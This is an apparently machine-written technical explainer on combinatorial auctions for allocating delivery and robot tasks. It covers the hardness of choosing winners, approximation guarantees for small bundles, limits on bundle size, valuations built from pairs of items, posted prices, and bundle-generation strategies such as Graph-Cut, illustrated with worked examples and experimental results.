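This rule makes an easy problem hard. A bid on a pair of tasks now uses up three things, one agent and two tasks. Suppose there are n trucks, n morning loads and n afternoon loads, and a list of feasible combinations of one truck, one morning load and one afternoon load. Deciding whether every truck can get a feasible combination, with no load given out twice, is the three-dimensional matching problem, which is NP-complete. The problem becomes an auction if every truck bids the same price on each pair of loads the list allows it. A method that always found the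 largest number of compatible bids would then solve the matching problem.

Lehmann and colleagues credit this result to van Hoesel and Müller (2001). *Concise Representations and Complexity of Combinatorial Assignment Problems* (Präntare, Osipov and Eriksson, 2022) shows the boundary for the case where each agent gets one bundle of at most k tasks. The problem is easy when k = 1, because it only matches agents to tasks one to one, but it is NP-hard from k = 2. If both the number of agents and k are fixed, it can again be solved in polynomial time, though the work grows very quickly with either.

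Choosing the winners also becomes hard under this rule when each bid covers an unbroken stretch of a row. Suppose n jobs each need time on the same machine, with three possible time slots per job. Deciding whether all the jobs fit is NP-complete, even though each slot is an unbroken stretch of time. Capping the number of winners has a similar effect. For example, if a shipper wants to deal with no more than ten carriers, choosing the winning bids is hard in general, even if carriers bid only on single lanes.

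### Guarantees for small bundles

When no bid covers more than k items, fast methods can give a much better guarantee than the general factor of √m. The simplest method accepts the highest bid, discards every bid that overlaps it, and repeats. Each accepted bid has at most k items, so it blocks at most k bids from the best combination, and none of those has a higher price. The total is therefore at least 1/k of the best possible. It can be nearly that low. For example, a bid of 10.10 for three items can block three bids of 10 each, which leaves the total at just over a third of the best possible.

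Better methods start with a set of accepted bids and improve it through swaps, adding a few new bids and removing the ones that overlap them. Berman (2000) judged swaps by the sum of squared prices instead of the sum of prices, which gives high bids more influence. This lowered the factor to about (k + 1)/2, and nobody improved on it for two decades.

The current records are two results from November 2026. *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) gives an algorithm with a factor of about 0.4226k plus a term that grows with the logarithm of k. The previous best was about 0.4621k plus a larger extra term. The algorithm sorts the bids into price bands with random boundaries and works down from the highest band. Inside a band it ignores price differences and tries to accept many bids, because better methods exist when all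 prices are equal. It then looks for swaps in which several new bids all overlap the same accepted bid, so the loss of that bid is counted only once against their combined gain.

For bundles of at most three items, Wang, Yu and Yu (2026), in *A (3/2 + ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing*, prove a factor as close to 1.5 as desired. The best earlier factor was 1.6908, from the same year. Their algorithm first compares swaps by prices raised to the power 12/7, which can miss gains. For example, replacing a bid of 16 with three bids of 6 raises the total price to 18 but lowers the sum of the powers. A second stage therefore checks every swap that adds up to three bids and accepts the best ones by their true prices.

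| Items per bid | Factor when taking the highest bid first | Best factor known | Factor that no fast method can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 2 | 1 (exact) | – |
| At most 3 | 3 | 1.5 + ε | 98/97 |
| At most k, for large k | k | about 0.42k | k/8 |

The limits in the last column hold under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The limit for three items, by Berman and Karpinski, appears in Lee, Svensson and Thiery (2024), *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection*. Lee and colleagues showed that the factor must grow in proportion to k, with a limit of about k/12. Minzer and Zheng (2025), in *Near Optimal Hardness of Approximating k-CSP*, raised that limit to about k/8.

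The guarantees also cover auctions in which each agent may win only one bundle, because the agent counts as one more item in the bid. A bid on a pair of items then becomes a set of three. For pairs, Präntare and colleagues' factor of (k + 2)/2 is 2, and the new result for sets of three improves this to just over 1.5.

For now, the new algorithms are of theoretical interest. Berman's method already came close to guaranteeing a factor of 2. To guarantee it, the first stage of Wang and colleagues' algorithm allows swaps that add as many as 15 bids at once, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 bids from 1,000. An auctioneer with a few hundred bids on triples would do better to run a solver and, if time runs out, take the best combination found so far.

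If the auctioneer is buying work, these factors apply to the saving, not the cost. Suppose the lowest separate bids total $1,000 and the best plan costs $700, a saving of $300. A method that guarantees a third of the best saving then finds a plan for at most $900, and one that guarantees two thirds finds a plan for at most $800.

Buyers can also limit the cost with a simple rule, as long as agents may skip tasks that others have already covered. The auctioneer repeatedly accepts the bid with the lowest price per task not yet covered. With at most three tasks per bid, the total is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 (about 1.83) times the lowest possible cost. If a bundle of three tasks in the cheapest plan has price c, the auctioneer pays at most c/3 for the first of its tasks to be covered, because the whole bundle is still available at that price per task. By the same reasoning, the auctioneer pays at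 most c/2 for the second and c for the third. With bids of any size on 100 tasks, this argument gives a factor of about 5.2, compared with the factor of 10 for selling 100 items. The argument assumes OR bids, so it does not apply to trucks that can take only one bundle each.

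## Limiting bundles to a few tasks

Limiting bundle size reduces the computation needed at every step of the auction. With fifty tasks and at most two per bid, each agent prices 1,275 bundles instead of about 10^15, and the auctioneer can find the winners quickly. But the bids no longer include the savings from trips that combine more tasks than the limit allows. The limit k can range from 1, which means a separate auction for each task, to the total number of tasks, which means no restriction.

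For the three cities on the line, with OR bids, the settings compare as follows.

| Size limit | Winning bids | Total of winning bids | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for P, A for Q, B for R | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | A for P and Q, B for R | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | A for P, Q and R | 7 | 7 |

Raising the limit from one to two corrects the price but leaves the routes unchanged. A could do all three tasks by driving only 7, but no bid shows this because a bid can cover at most two tasks. A's bids of 4 for P and 7 for Q and R add up to 11, so the auctioneer sends B to R instead.

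### A higher limit can make the plan worse

Raising the limit never raises the total of the winning bids, because every earlier bid is still possible, but it can increase the distance driven. Suppose A starts at 0, B starts at 21, and four cities P, Q, R and S lie at 8, 9, 10 and 14.

| Size limit | A visits | B visits | Total of winning bids | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R | S | 34 | 17 |
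| 2 | P, Q | R, S | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | P, Q, R | S | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | – | all four | 13 | 13 |

With a limit of one, A wins three cities separately and covers them in a single drive of 10. With a limit of two, R has to be won in a pair or alone. A bids 10 for R alone, although driving there from Q would add only 1. B bids 11 for R and S together, only 4 more than for S alone. The auctioneer therefore gives R to B, and the total distance rises from 17 to 20.

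The auctioneer ranks the plans by their bids, which can overstate the cost for the same reason as in the separate auctions. Raising the limit reduces the overstatement more for some plans than for others, so it can make the ranking worse before further increases improve it.

### When agents may win only one bundle

Under XOR bids, each agent can win only one bundle, so if bundles are limited to k tasks, n agents can take at most nk tasks between them. With two agents and three cities on the line, a limit of one city per bundle leaves one city unserved, and the auctioneer's integer program has no solution.

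For n agents to cover all m tasks, the limit k must be at least m/n, rounded up. Five robots with fifty tasks need a limit of at least ten, which still allows each robot 13.4 billion possible bundles, so the limit no longer helps much. If nk equals m, every agent must also take a full bundle, even an agent that is far from all the work.

An auctioneer can avoid this by letting agents win several bids, or by adding a fallback bid for each task at a high price, such as an outside carrier's rate. The fallback keeps the program solvable, but the auctioneer may end up paying that rate often. Letting agents win several bids only makes sense if they can do all the work they win, for instance by returning to a depot to reload between trips.

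### A worst-case bound for round trips

The loss from a size limit has a simple upper bound if agents may win any number of bundles, each bid is the length of the shortest round trip from the agent's base through the bundle's cities, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

In the cheapest plan without a limit, an agent's tour of m cities can be cut into ⌈m/k⌉ consecutive pieces (m/k rounded up) of at most k cities each. The agent can drive each piece as a separate round trip by following the original tour and skipping the cities outside the piece. Skipping a city never makes a trip longer, so no piece costs more than the whole tour, and the pieces together cost at most ⌈m/k⌉ times as much. The agent can bid on each piece, so the auctioneer can always choose these bids or a cheaper combination. The winners' actual driving never costs more than their bids, because they can always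 make the trips separately.

If m now stands for the total number of tasks, the limited auction costs at most ⌈m/k⌉ times the optimum, even if one agent did everything in the cheapest plan. For fifty cities, the bound is 25 times the optimum with pairs and 5 times with bundles of ten. If vehicles fill up, so that no tour in the cheapest plan can have more than ten stops, pairs cost at most five times the optimum and triples at most four times.

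The bound is tight for a distant cluster. Suppose ten cities lie close together, 100 miles from every agent. One agent could serve them all by driving about 200 miles. If bundles are limited to two cities, each agent bids about 200 miles for any pair, and the auctioneer needs five pairs, so the winning bids total about 1,000 miles. The distance driven depends on who wins. If the agents are all exactly the same distance away, their bids tie, and the auctioneer could give all five pairs to one agent, which would make a single trip of about 200 miles. If five different agents win, they drive about 1,000 miles in total.

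Breaking ties in favor of agents that already have work does not close the gap, because tiny differences in distance can settle the winners. Suppose four customers are at the corners of a tiny square, and four depots are far away, one straight out from each corner and slightly nearer to it than the other depots are. *A Graph Matching Based Approach for the Multi-Depot Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (Chandwani, M R and colleagues, 2026) uses a layout of this kind to test a related routing method. With a limit of one, each depot wins its own customer, and four vehicles drive the full distance out and back where one would do. With a limit of two, the shortest routes pair neighboring corners, so opposite sides of the square go to different depots and two vehicles make the trip. These results match the factors of 4 and 2 that the bound allows.

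The increase in distance is smaller than this on most maps. Cutting a tour between stops a and b adds c(a, h) + c(h, b) − c(a, b), where h is the agent's base and c is the distance between two places. This is almost nothing if the route passes close to the base at that point, and about twice the distance to the base if a and b are next to each other. Small bundles therefore add little travel for agents whose customers surround them, and a lot for agents whose customers are clustered far away.

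### When small bundles contain all the information

Limiting bundles to k tasks loses nothing if the tasks fall into separate groups of at most k and synergy exists only within a group. An agent that bids on every bundle within each group can then win any collection of tasks at its true cost, because the costs of different groups add up.

Groups usually overlap, however. Task 1 may go well with task 2, and task 2 with task 3. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005), in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations*, study values in which the interactions involve at most k items at a time. With k = 2, each item has a value of its own and each pair has a bonus or a penalty. The value of a bundle is the sum of everything inside it:

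v(S) = sum of v(i) over the items in S + sum of w(i, j) over the pairs in S,

where w(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}).

A bidder with such values only has to report its values for single items and pairs. For fifty items, these 1,275 numbers determine the value of every bundle. Conitzer and colleagues show that the amount of communication stays manageable for any fixed k. But if the auctioneer can only ask what particular bundles are worth, the communication becomes unmanageable once k grows with the number of items, however slowly.

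Choosing the allocation is NP-hard even with k = 2, although the auctioneer can quickly choose among ordinary bids on pairs. An agent that wins ten items through ordinary pair bids wins five pairs, but if every pair of those items interacts, the auctioneer has to keep track of 45 interactions.

The difference also affects what the bids can express. Feige, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes*, consider a bidder for whom single items are worthless and every pair in a bundle adds 1 to its value. Twelve items contain 66 pairs, so the full set is worth 66. If the bidder can only place ordinary bids on pairs, its best option is to bid 1 on each, and at most six of those bids can win together, for a total of 6. Bids on triples raise the total to 12, and bids on bundles of four raise it to 18. Bidding more than a pair is worth would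 also raise the total, but it would bring back the exposure problem. In general, with m items, bids on at most k items understate the value of the full set by a factor of (m − 1)/(k − 1), so no fixed limit is enough as m grows. If the auctioneer instead treats the bids on pairs as interactions and adds them all up, it gets the full 66.

### Do driving costs have this form?

Simply adding up the interactions between pairs of tasks can give the wrong cost for a larger bundle. On the line, A's separate costs for the three cities add up to 16, and the synergies of the three pairs are 4, 4 and 5. Subtracting the synergies gives 3, but the trip to all three cities costs 7. The difference is the first four miles, which all three separate trips share. The separate costs count those miles three times and the pair synergies subtract them three times, so the total leaves them out.

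This method does worse on a distant cluster. If any set of its cities costs the same as one, the method would price four cities at distance 1 at 4 − 6 = −2. Feige and colleagues prove that when every non-empty set has the same value, sums of interactions among at most k items must misjudge some sets by a factor that grows at least in proportion to m/k².

For some road networks, though, a different rule recovers the exact costs from single and pair prices. Suppose the network has no loops, so only one route joins any two places, and each agent makes round trips from its base. The synergy of two cities is then twice the length of road that their trips share. To find the synergy of a larger bundle, the auctioneer ranks its pairs from highest synergy to lowest and adds up their synergies in that order, skipping any pair whose cities the earlier pairs already connect. This counts each stretch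 of shared road the right number of times, because the road a new city shares with the earlier cities is the longest stretch it shares with any one of them.

The rule also fits the one-way trips in the line example, since both agents start outside the row of cities. For A, it takes the pair Q and R, with a synergy of 5, then P and Q, with a synergy of 4, and skips the last pair. The total synergy is 9, so all three cities cost 16 − 9 = 7. For B, the two synergies are 7 and 5, so the cost is 20 − 12 = 8. With a limit of two cities per bundle, the bids therefore contain enough information for the auctioneer to find the plan that costs 7, but the standard rule of adding up the winning bids does not use it. On a real road network with loops, this calculation is only an approximation.

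### Guarantees when complements are small

Items with positive synergy are also called complements. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements*, Abraham, Babaioff and colleagues (2012) use values like those of Conitzer and colleagues, but allow bonuses and not penalties. Each bonus belongs to a group of at most r items, and a bidder gets it only by winning the whole group. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time on average, and the total value it achieves is on average at least 1/r of the highest possible. No fast method can do substantially better for large r unless P = NP.

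Simple greedy methods fail here. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for item 1, and another values each of a hundred other items at 1, but only if it also has item 1. Selling item 1 to its highest bidder earns the auctioneer 10, while the second bidder would value the full set at 100.

Abraham and colleagues instead solve a linear program that may split items among bidders, so a bidder can hold half of each item in a pair and get half the bonus. To turn these shares into whole items, their algorithm picks a random bidder and a random threshold between 0 and 1, gives the bidder every unsold item of which it holds at least that share, and repeats until no items are left. Because the threshold is the same for all items, a bidder that holds half of both items in a pair gets either both or neither, unless another bidder has already taken one. All bidders' shares in a group of r items add up to r, so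 a bidder's chance of getting the whole group is at least 1/r of its share.

This algorithm does not give bidders a reason to be honest, but Abraham and colleagues also built an auction in which no bidder can gain on average by misreporting its values. Its guarantee is a factor that grows with (log m)^r, compared with √m for auctions with unrestricted complements. With pairs, and ignoring constants, (ln m)² drops below √m at around 5,500 items, so the improvement only shows in very large sales.

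The auctioneer can get much closer to the optimum when all the bonuses are for pairs of items linked on a known planar map (one that can be drawn with no lines crossing), as with spectrum licenses for neighboring regions. The auctioneer sorts the items into, say, 21 layers by their distance from a starting item, putting items whose distances differ by a multiple of 21 in the same layer. Dropping one layer breaks the map into pieces simple enough to solve exactly. The auctioneer does this for each layer and keeps the best result. Every item belongs to one layer and every link touches at most two, so some layer accounts for no more than 2/21 of the optimal value. The auctioneer therefore gets at least 90 percent of the optimum, and suitable payments make honest bidding each bidder's best choice.

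Feige and colleagues also allow for substitutes. In their example, a bidder wants the same radio band in two neighboring regions. Either band A or band B would do, but the bidder can use only one of them. They describe such a value as the maximum over several lists of bonuses for groups of items, with one list for each way of using the items. The level k of a value is the size of the largest group in any of the lists. Values at level 1 have no complements, and the highest level covers every value that never falls when the bidder gets more items. The synergies on a road network without loops belong to level 2, because each way of connecting the cities through pairs is one such list.

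If all the bidders are at level k, an algorithm by Feige and colleagues gets within a factor of k + 1 of the highest total value. It first solves a linear program over whole bundles, then uses the probabilities in the solution to draw one tentative bundle for each bidder. The bidders take turns in random order, and each keeps whatever is left of its bundle. For any group of k items in a bidder's bundle, at most k other bidders on average want any of those items, so the bidder comes before all of them with a probability of at least 1/(k + 1). To solve the program, the auctioneer must be able to ask each bidder which bundle it would buy at given item prices. If the auctioneer is buying work, such factors again apply to the saving, here measured against a fixed price per task.

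Feige and colleagues also bound the loss when all items are sold at the same time in separate auctions and each winner pays its bid. In an equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own bids, the total value is at least 1/(2k) of the highest possible. They consider a bidder that switches to bidding 2k times the average price of each item it would get in the best allocation. It wins each item with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(2k), and so wins a whole group of k with a probability of at least one half. Since no bidder gains from such a switch, the total value in equilibrium is at least 1/(4k) of the highest possible, and a more careful version of the argument improves this to 1/(2k). In some auctions the loss grows in proportion to k.

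### Pairs only on random maps

Chandwani and colleagues tested an auction limited to single customers and pairs on a delivery problem with several depots. Their base set has 100 random maps, each with 100 customers and 10 depots. Every depot bids the shortest round trip for each customer and each pair, unless the load would exceed the vehicle's capacity. There are 5,050 bundles, and the auctioneer keeps only the lowest bid for each. A depot can send out several vehicles, so the two-customer limit never leaves customers unserved.

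Chandwani and colleagues compared the auction with two other methods, both of which assign customers to depots. One then sends each vehicle to the nearest remaining customer whose order still fits, and the other plans the routes with OR-Tools, Google's optimization software. The auction's tours were consistently shorter than both methods' at vehicle capacities of 100 and 150, though the margins are shown only in charts. The auction's tours remained shorter as the capacity varied, except where vehicles could carry far more than customers ordered. There the nearest-customer method sometimes matched or beat the auction, because it could serve many customers with one vehicle in a trip while the auction still sent out a vehicle for every two customers.

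The win over OR-Tools shows that pairs are competitive with a quick routing run, but it does not show that longer routes add nothing. OR-Tools could also have chosen any plan made of singles and pairs within each depot's area, so it could lose only if it stopped before finding the best routes or if the assignment had tied customers to the wrong depots.

Chandwani and colleagues mainly aimed to replace the auction with a faster method. With at most two customers per tour, finding the cheapest plan is a matching problem, which they prove can be solved exactly in polynomial time for any number of depots. They then tested two faster approximations. Match-First pairs customers across the whole map and assigns each pair to a nearby depot. Cluster-First assigns each customer to the nearest depot, then pairs customers who share a depot.

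| Maps | Method | Mean tour length | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers, 10 depots | Auction, exact solver | 5,305 | 479 ms |
| | Match-First | 5,411 | 4.8 ms |
| | Cluster-First | 5,626 | 3.3 ms |
| 1,000 customers, 20 depots | Auction, approximate | 34,360 | 31–37 s |
| | Match-First | 32,979 | about 1.1 s |
| | Cluster-First | 33,215 | 69–83 ms |

These lengths come from tests in which some pairs were too heavy for one vehicle. The times on the larger maps also cover a second set of tests. On the 50 larger maps, the exact solver did not finish, so the auction chose its winners by a greedy pass followed by swaps, and it fell behind. The bids were as good as before, so the gap comes from how the auctioneer picked the winners. Chandwani and colleagues estimate that exact matching would take about ten seconds on maps of this size, less time than the approximate auction took.

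They left bundles of up to four customers out of the larger tests because 1,000 customers already form 166 million triples. But their theory shows that joining two pairs into one tour of four never makes the plan longer if the vehicle has room, and halves the distance when all four customers are at the same distant spot.

### Pairs and triples in a freight exchange

Los, Schulte and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Combinatorial Auctions for Dynamic and Large-Scale Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, measured the effect of adding small bundles to an auction that already works well with single orders. They built six test cases of 2,000 orders each from more than 12,000 orders on Quicargo, a Dutch freight platform. Each order has a pickup and a delivery, both with time windows. Half the orders start out with a carrier, and the rest appear during the ten simulated days. The platform auctions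 each order repeatedly, and carriers bid the marginal cost of adding it to their current routes. An order moves to the lowest bidder if that bid is below the cost of its current arrangement.

For the bundled version, the platform also put together three pairs and one triple for each new order. Los and colleagues ran three comparisons.

| Carriers | Auctions per order without bundles | Auctions per order with bundles | Average cut in travel cost | Computing time |
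|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 50 | 4.1% | 10 times as long |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 1.6% | about the same |
| 500 | 30 | 30 | 1.7% | twice as long |

The first comparison overstates the benefit of bundles, because the version with bundles also held five times as many auctions. Repeating the single-order auctions 50 times instead of 10 cut travel costs by about 2.6 percent, more than half of the 4.1 percent. With equal numbers of auctions, bundles made two of the six cases slightly worse, and the average number of orders that no carrier took rose from 0.5 to 1.5 out of 2,000.

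Los and colleagues suspected that bundles mattered little because shippers' price limits were high enough for carriers to accept most orders singly. They lowered the limits from 2.5 to 2 times the direct travel cost and raised the number of carriers to 500 to keep orders from going unserved. In this third comparison, bundles reduced travel costs in all six cases, by 0.1 to 2.7 percent, and a run took about four hours instead of two.

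These gains are much smaller than the 30 percent that the unrestricted auction saves in the line example, partly because single-order bids already reflect some of the synergy. A carrier that passes through a town quotes a low price for another load there, and it can win related orders one after another. Bundles help only where neither order is worth taking without the other. The platform also tried only four bundles per order, so the results don't show what all possible pairs would have achieved.

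Sharing orders mattered much more than bundling them. In a separate test with 1,000 orders and 1,000 carriers, where the simulation assigned the initial orders at random, travel costs fell by up to 79 percent compared with each carrier serving only its own orders. When each order started with a carrier based near its pickup point, costs still fell by up to 70 percent.

### Posting prices for small bundles

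So far, the auctioneer has collected all the bids before deciding. But sometimes buyers arrive one at a time and want an immediate answer, so the seller can only post prices. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) shows that posted prices can come within a factor proportional to k of the highest possible total value if the buyers are at level k of the hierarchy by Feige and colleagues.

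In *Online Resource Allocation via Static Bundle Pricing*, Fotakis, Platanos and Tolias (2025) study the most extreme complements, where each buyer wants one particular set of at most d items and gets nothing from part of it. The seller knows which sets the buyers want and how likely each value is, but not the actual values. It sets its prices before the first buyer arrives, charges everyone the same prices, and never changes them. Fotakis and colleagues compare the average result with that of a prophet who knows every buyer's value in advance.

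If there is one copy of each item, item prices already come within a factor of d + 1, and they cannot do better in general. Pricing bundles helps when there are more copies. With at least B copies of every item, the factor for bundle prices grows only in proportion to d^(1/B). For bundles of up to 16 items, d^(1/B) is 16 with one copy, 4 with two and 2 with four. The constants in the proof come to more than 100, so these numbers show how the loss grows but do not predict the result of a real sale.

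To set the prices, the seller solves a linear program with the stock set below its actual level, which leaves a reserve for unexpectedly high demand. For each bundle, the solution gives a value below which the seller should refuse to sell. The seller offers unlimited copies at a price just above that value, and at most a few at the value itself. The same method works for a network in which each buyer wants to send one unit from one place to another along any route, such as a load that could travel over any of several chains of lanes.

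No method that decides as buyers arrive can avoid a loss that grows with d. For a single copy of each item, the proof arranges the buyers in groups so that bundles within a group never overlap, while any two bundles from different groups share an item. A sale to one group therefore rules out sales to all the others. Each buyer in a group of t buyers is willing to pay with probability 1/t, so the seller makes about one sale in whichever group it commits to. With enough groups, there is a good chance that all t buyers in one of them are willing to pay, and the prophet picks that group. For B copies, the lower limit on the loss grows roughly like d^(1/(B+1)), slightly slower than the factor that bundle prices achieve.

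## Choosing which bundles to bid on

A size limit removes large bundles even when one of them is an agent's best offer, like A's bid of 7 for all three cities on the line. An agent could instead bid on a few bundles of any size. If A and B each bid on the three single cities and on the full set, the auctioneer finds the plan that costs 7. This takes four bids per agent, while a limit of two cities per bundle takes six and misses the plan. Choosing which bundles to price and bid on is called bundle generation.

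*Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006* (Dias, Jones and colleagues, 2006) says a good strategy for choosing bundles should produce few of them, spread them over the possible allocations, favor profitable ones, and work quickly. The first two aims conflict because a short list leaves out most allocations. The tutorial adds that economists had mostly not studied the question, because the right choice depends on the kind of task. Robots that visit places can group places that are close together. Other tasks need a different relation, as Di Caro (2019) notes in *Lecture 31*. An airline, for example, needs to group the slots that make up a flight.

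### Growing bundles from near neighbors

In *Robot Exploration with Combinatorial Auctions*, Berhault, Huang and colleagues (2003) designed several bidding strategies for robots that have to visit targets in partly unknown terrain. In the simplest, Three-Combination, a robot bids on every bundle of up to three targets. This strategy limits bundles only by size and ignores the map.

A compromise, similar to the Smart-Combination strategy, is to bid on all the small bundles and a selection of promising larger ones. With twenty targets, a robot might bid on the 210 singles and pairs and on the hundred larger bundles with the lowest cost per target. Finding those hundred is difficult because there are over a million candidates, and the robot has to calculate each bundle's cost before it can compare them.

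A Nearest-Neighbor strategy avoids that search by growing each bundle from a starting target. In the simplest version, the robot bids on the target alone, adds the nearest remaining target and bids on the pair, and continues until the bundle contains every target. It repeats this from every other starting target. Twenty targets give at most 381 different bundles, because all twenty chains end with the same full set.

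The tutorial by Dias and colleagues has an example with two robots and four targets, here called P, Q, R and S. P and Q are 21 apart, as are R and S, but the two pairs are more than 100 apart. Starting from P, a robot bids on P, then on P and Q. The nearest remaining target to Q is S, at 107, so the next bundle is P, Q and S, and the last is all four. Building a chain like this from each target produces 11 of the 15 possible bundles. The missing ones are the four pairs that combine targets from opposite sides, which should be poor bundles for any robot.

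### A run of Graph-Cut

Graph-Cut works in the opposite direction. The robot first bids on the full set of targets, then divides the set into two groups and bids on each. It keeps dividing and bidding until it reaches single targets. Each time, it picks the division with the largest sum of distances between all pairs of targets in different groups. This is the maximum cut of a graph in which every target is a point and every pair of points has a line between them.

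In the four-target example, the possible first cuts compare as follows.

| One group | Other group | Sum of distances between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | R, S | 107 + 109 + 109 + 107 = 432 |
| P, R | Q, S | 21 + 109 + 109 + 21 = 260 |
| P, S | Q, R | 21 + 107 + 107 + 21 = 256 |
| Any single target | The other three | 21 + 107 + 109 = 237 |

The cut in the first row has the largest sum of distances between the groups, so the robot bids on P and Q together and on R and S together. The distances among the four targets always add up to 474, so the cut with the largest sum between the groups has the smallest sum inside them and tends to keep neighbors together. Each pair can then only be cut into two single targets. The robots end up with seven bundles and bid the length of the shortest route for each.

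| Bundle | Robot 1's bid | Robot 2's bid |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 172 | 176 |
| P, Q | 107 | 106 |
| R, S | 44 | 48 |
| P | 86 | 90 |
| Q | 91 | 85 |
| R | 23 | 41 |
| S | 37 | 27 |

Each robot may win one bundle. The auctioneer gives R and S to robot 1 and P and Q to robot 2, for a total cost of 44 + 106 = 150, the lowest of the sixteen ways to divide the targets. If the targets were auctioned separately, robot 1 would win P and R, and robot 2 would win Q and S. Both robots would then have to cross from one side to the other, and the total cost would be 130 + 134 = 264.

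Each cut splits one bundle into two smaller ones and adds both to the list. Splitting m targets into single targets takes m − 1 cuts, so the list has 1 + 2(m − 1) = 2m − 1 bundles. That is 39 bundles for twenty targets and 99 for fifty.

The robot also has to find the cuts, and finding a maximum cut is NP-hard. Twenty targets have 524,287 possible first cuts, which a computer can check one by one, but fifty have about 5.6 × 10^14. An approximation is enough here, so the robot can start from any division into two groups and move one target at a time to the other group as long as this raises the sum of the distances between the groups. When no move helps, each target's distances to the other group add up to at least as much as those to its own, so the cut has at least half of the total distance between all pairs of targets.

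Graph-Cut reduces the load on the communication channel and the auctioneer more than the load on the robot. Its first bundle contains every target, so computing an exact bid for that bundle requires a full run of the Held-Karp method. This is infeasible with fifty targets, so the robot has to compute bids for its 99 bundles with a quick method such as cheapest insertion.

### Three robots and twenty targets

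Dias and colleagues report an experiment in which three robots had to visit five clusters of four targets each. The robots knew the terrain, and each door had a 25 percent chance of being closed. The table gives the average results and the number of bids the rules imply for one auction of all twenty targets.

| Strategy | Bids in one auction | Bids reported | Team cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single targets | 60 | 635.1 | 426.5 |
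| Three-Combination | 4,050 | 20,506.5 | 247.9 |
| Graph-Cut | 117 | 1,112.1 | 184.1 |
| Optimal plan | – | – | 184.4 |

With single bids, the robots drove 2.3 times as far as necessary. With Three-Combination, they drove 34 percent farther than necessary, and Graph-Cut eliminated the excess with about a twentieth as many bids. Graph-Cut's total distance was slightly below the optimum, which the tutorial attributes to discretization.

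The reported numbers of bids are five to eleven times too high for a single auction. Under Three-Combination, each robot wins at most one bundle, so three robots could take at most nine of the 20 targets in one auction and must have held more. If they auctioned the remaining targets again after every visit, the single-target strategy would need 3 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 630 bids, Graph-Cut 3 × (39 + 37 + … + 1) = 1,200, and Three-Combination 22,575. All three figures are within 10 percent of the reported ones, so the reported counts almost certainly cover a whole mission with repeated auctions. The reported counts for Graph-Cut and Three-Combination may be lower than these figures because robots sometimes reached targets at about the same time and one auction served for both.

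Three-Combination makes 20,506 bids because it plans the mission many times, looking at most three targets ahead each time, while Graph-Cut bids on the whole mission every time. A robot using Three-Combination may therefore start on a cluster that seems to need little travel and leave another isolated at the far end of the building.

The layout also suits Graph-Cut, which looks for groups, because the targets are tightly clustered. The experiment does not show how well the strategy works when targets are spread evenly over a map. Berhault and colleagues conclude more broadly that combinatorial auctions generally led to much better team performance than single-item auctions and came close to an optimal centralized method.

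### When the cut falls in the wrong place

Graph-Cut places its cuts based only on the targets, not on where the robots are. Suppose targets P, Q, R and S lie on a road at 2, 4, 6 and 10, with robot A at 0 and robot B at 11. The shortest plan sends A to P, Q and R, a distance of 6, and B to S, a distance of 1, for a total of 7.

Cutting off S gives a sum of 8 + 6 + 4 = 18, but separating P and Q from R and S gives 4 + 8 + 2 + 6 = 20. Graph-Cut therefore makes the second split, and no agent bids on P, Q and R together. The auctioneer's best total with the seven available bundles is 9, for example by sending A to P and Q for 4 and B to R and S for 5. Three-Combination or a Nearest-Neighbor chain starting from P would have included the missing bundle.

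The sparse list matters more when there are many targets. Suppose three robots share a map, make the same cuts and may win one bundle each. They can then cover twenty targets in only four ways using bundles from the list. One robot takes everything, two robots take a half each, or three robots take one half and the two parts of the other, where either half can be the one that is split. Counting which robot gets which group, the auctioneer compares 21 allocations out of about 3.5 billion. The near-optimal result in the experiment is therefore surprising at first, but the repeated auctions probably help a good deal, because the robots divide the remaining targets again after every visit and can correct an earlier choice.

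No strategy that leaves out bundles can guarantee that the optimal bundles are among the bids. Suppose agent A omits a bundle, and the other agents can do the tasks in it only at high cost but can do all the remaining tasks at almost no cost. The lowest-cost plan then gives A exactly the bundle it omitted. A cannot rule this out by studying its own costs, because the outcome also depends on the other agents' costs, which only they know.

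Under OR bids, leaving out a bundle is risky only if the bundle has synergy, because the auctioneer can assemble any other bundle from A's bids on its parts.

An agent can limit the damage with a few extra bids. Under OR bids, adding a bid on each single task keeps the previous section's worst-case bound for round trips, under which the plan costs at most m times the optimum for m tasks. That bound is weak, but without the single-task bids there is none. Under XOR bids, a bid on the full set ensures that the auctioneer can always assign every task. Three-Combination does not ensure this.

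### Straight lines first, real paths second

The strategies so far assume that the robot knows the distances between the targets, but searching a map for every path can take too long when new tasks keep arriving. Dahlquist and colleagues therefore generate bundles in two stages. The first uses straight-line distances, which take almost no time to compute, and the second plans real paths for the best candidates.

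In the first stage, each robot builds a tree of possible task sequences. It starts with the six tasks nearest to its position, branches from each to the five nearest remaining tasks, then from each of those to the next four, and so on with widths of 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Every point in the tree is a bundle of the tasks on the path to it. A tree three tasks deep holds 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 sequences, one six deep holds 4,836, and one nine deep holds 24,276. By comparison, there are more than 9 × 10^14 sequences of up to nine tasks out of fifty.

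In the second stage, the robot ranks the candidates by straight-line length and computes the true cost of the most promising first. It can replace estimates with true costs as it goes to keep the ranking useful, and it stops after 1,500 bundles. This limit covers every candidate for the shallowest tree and about 6 percent for the deepest. Because the robot stores the paths it finds, it soon reuses more paths than it computes.

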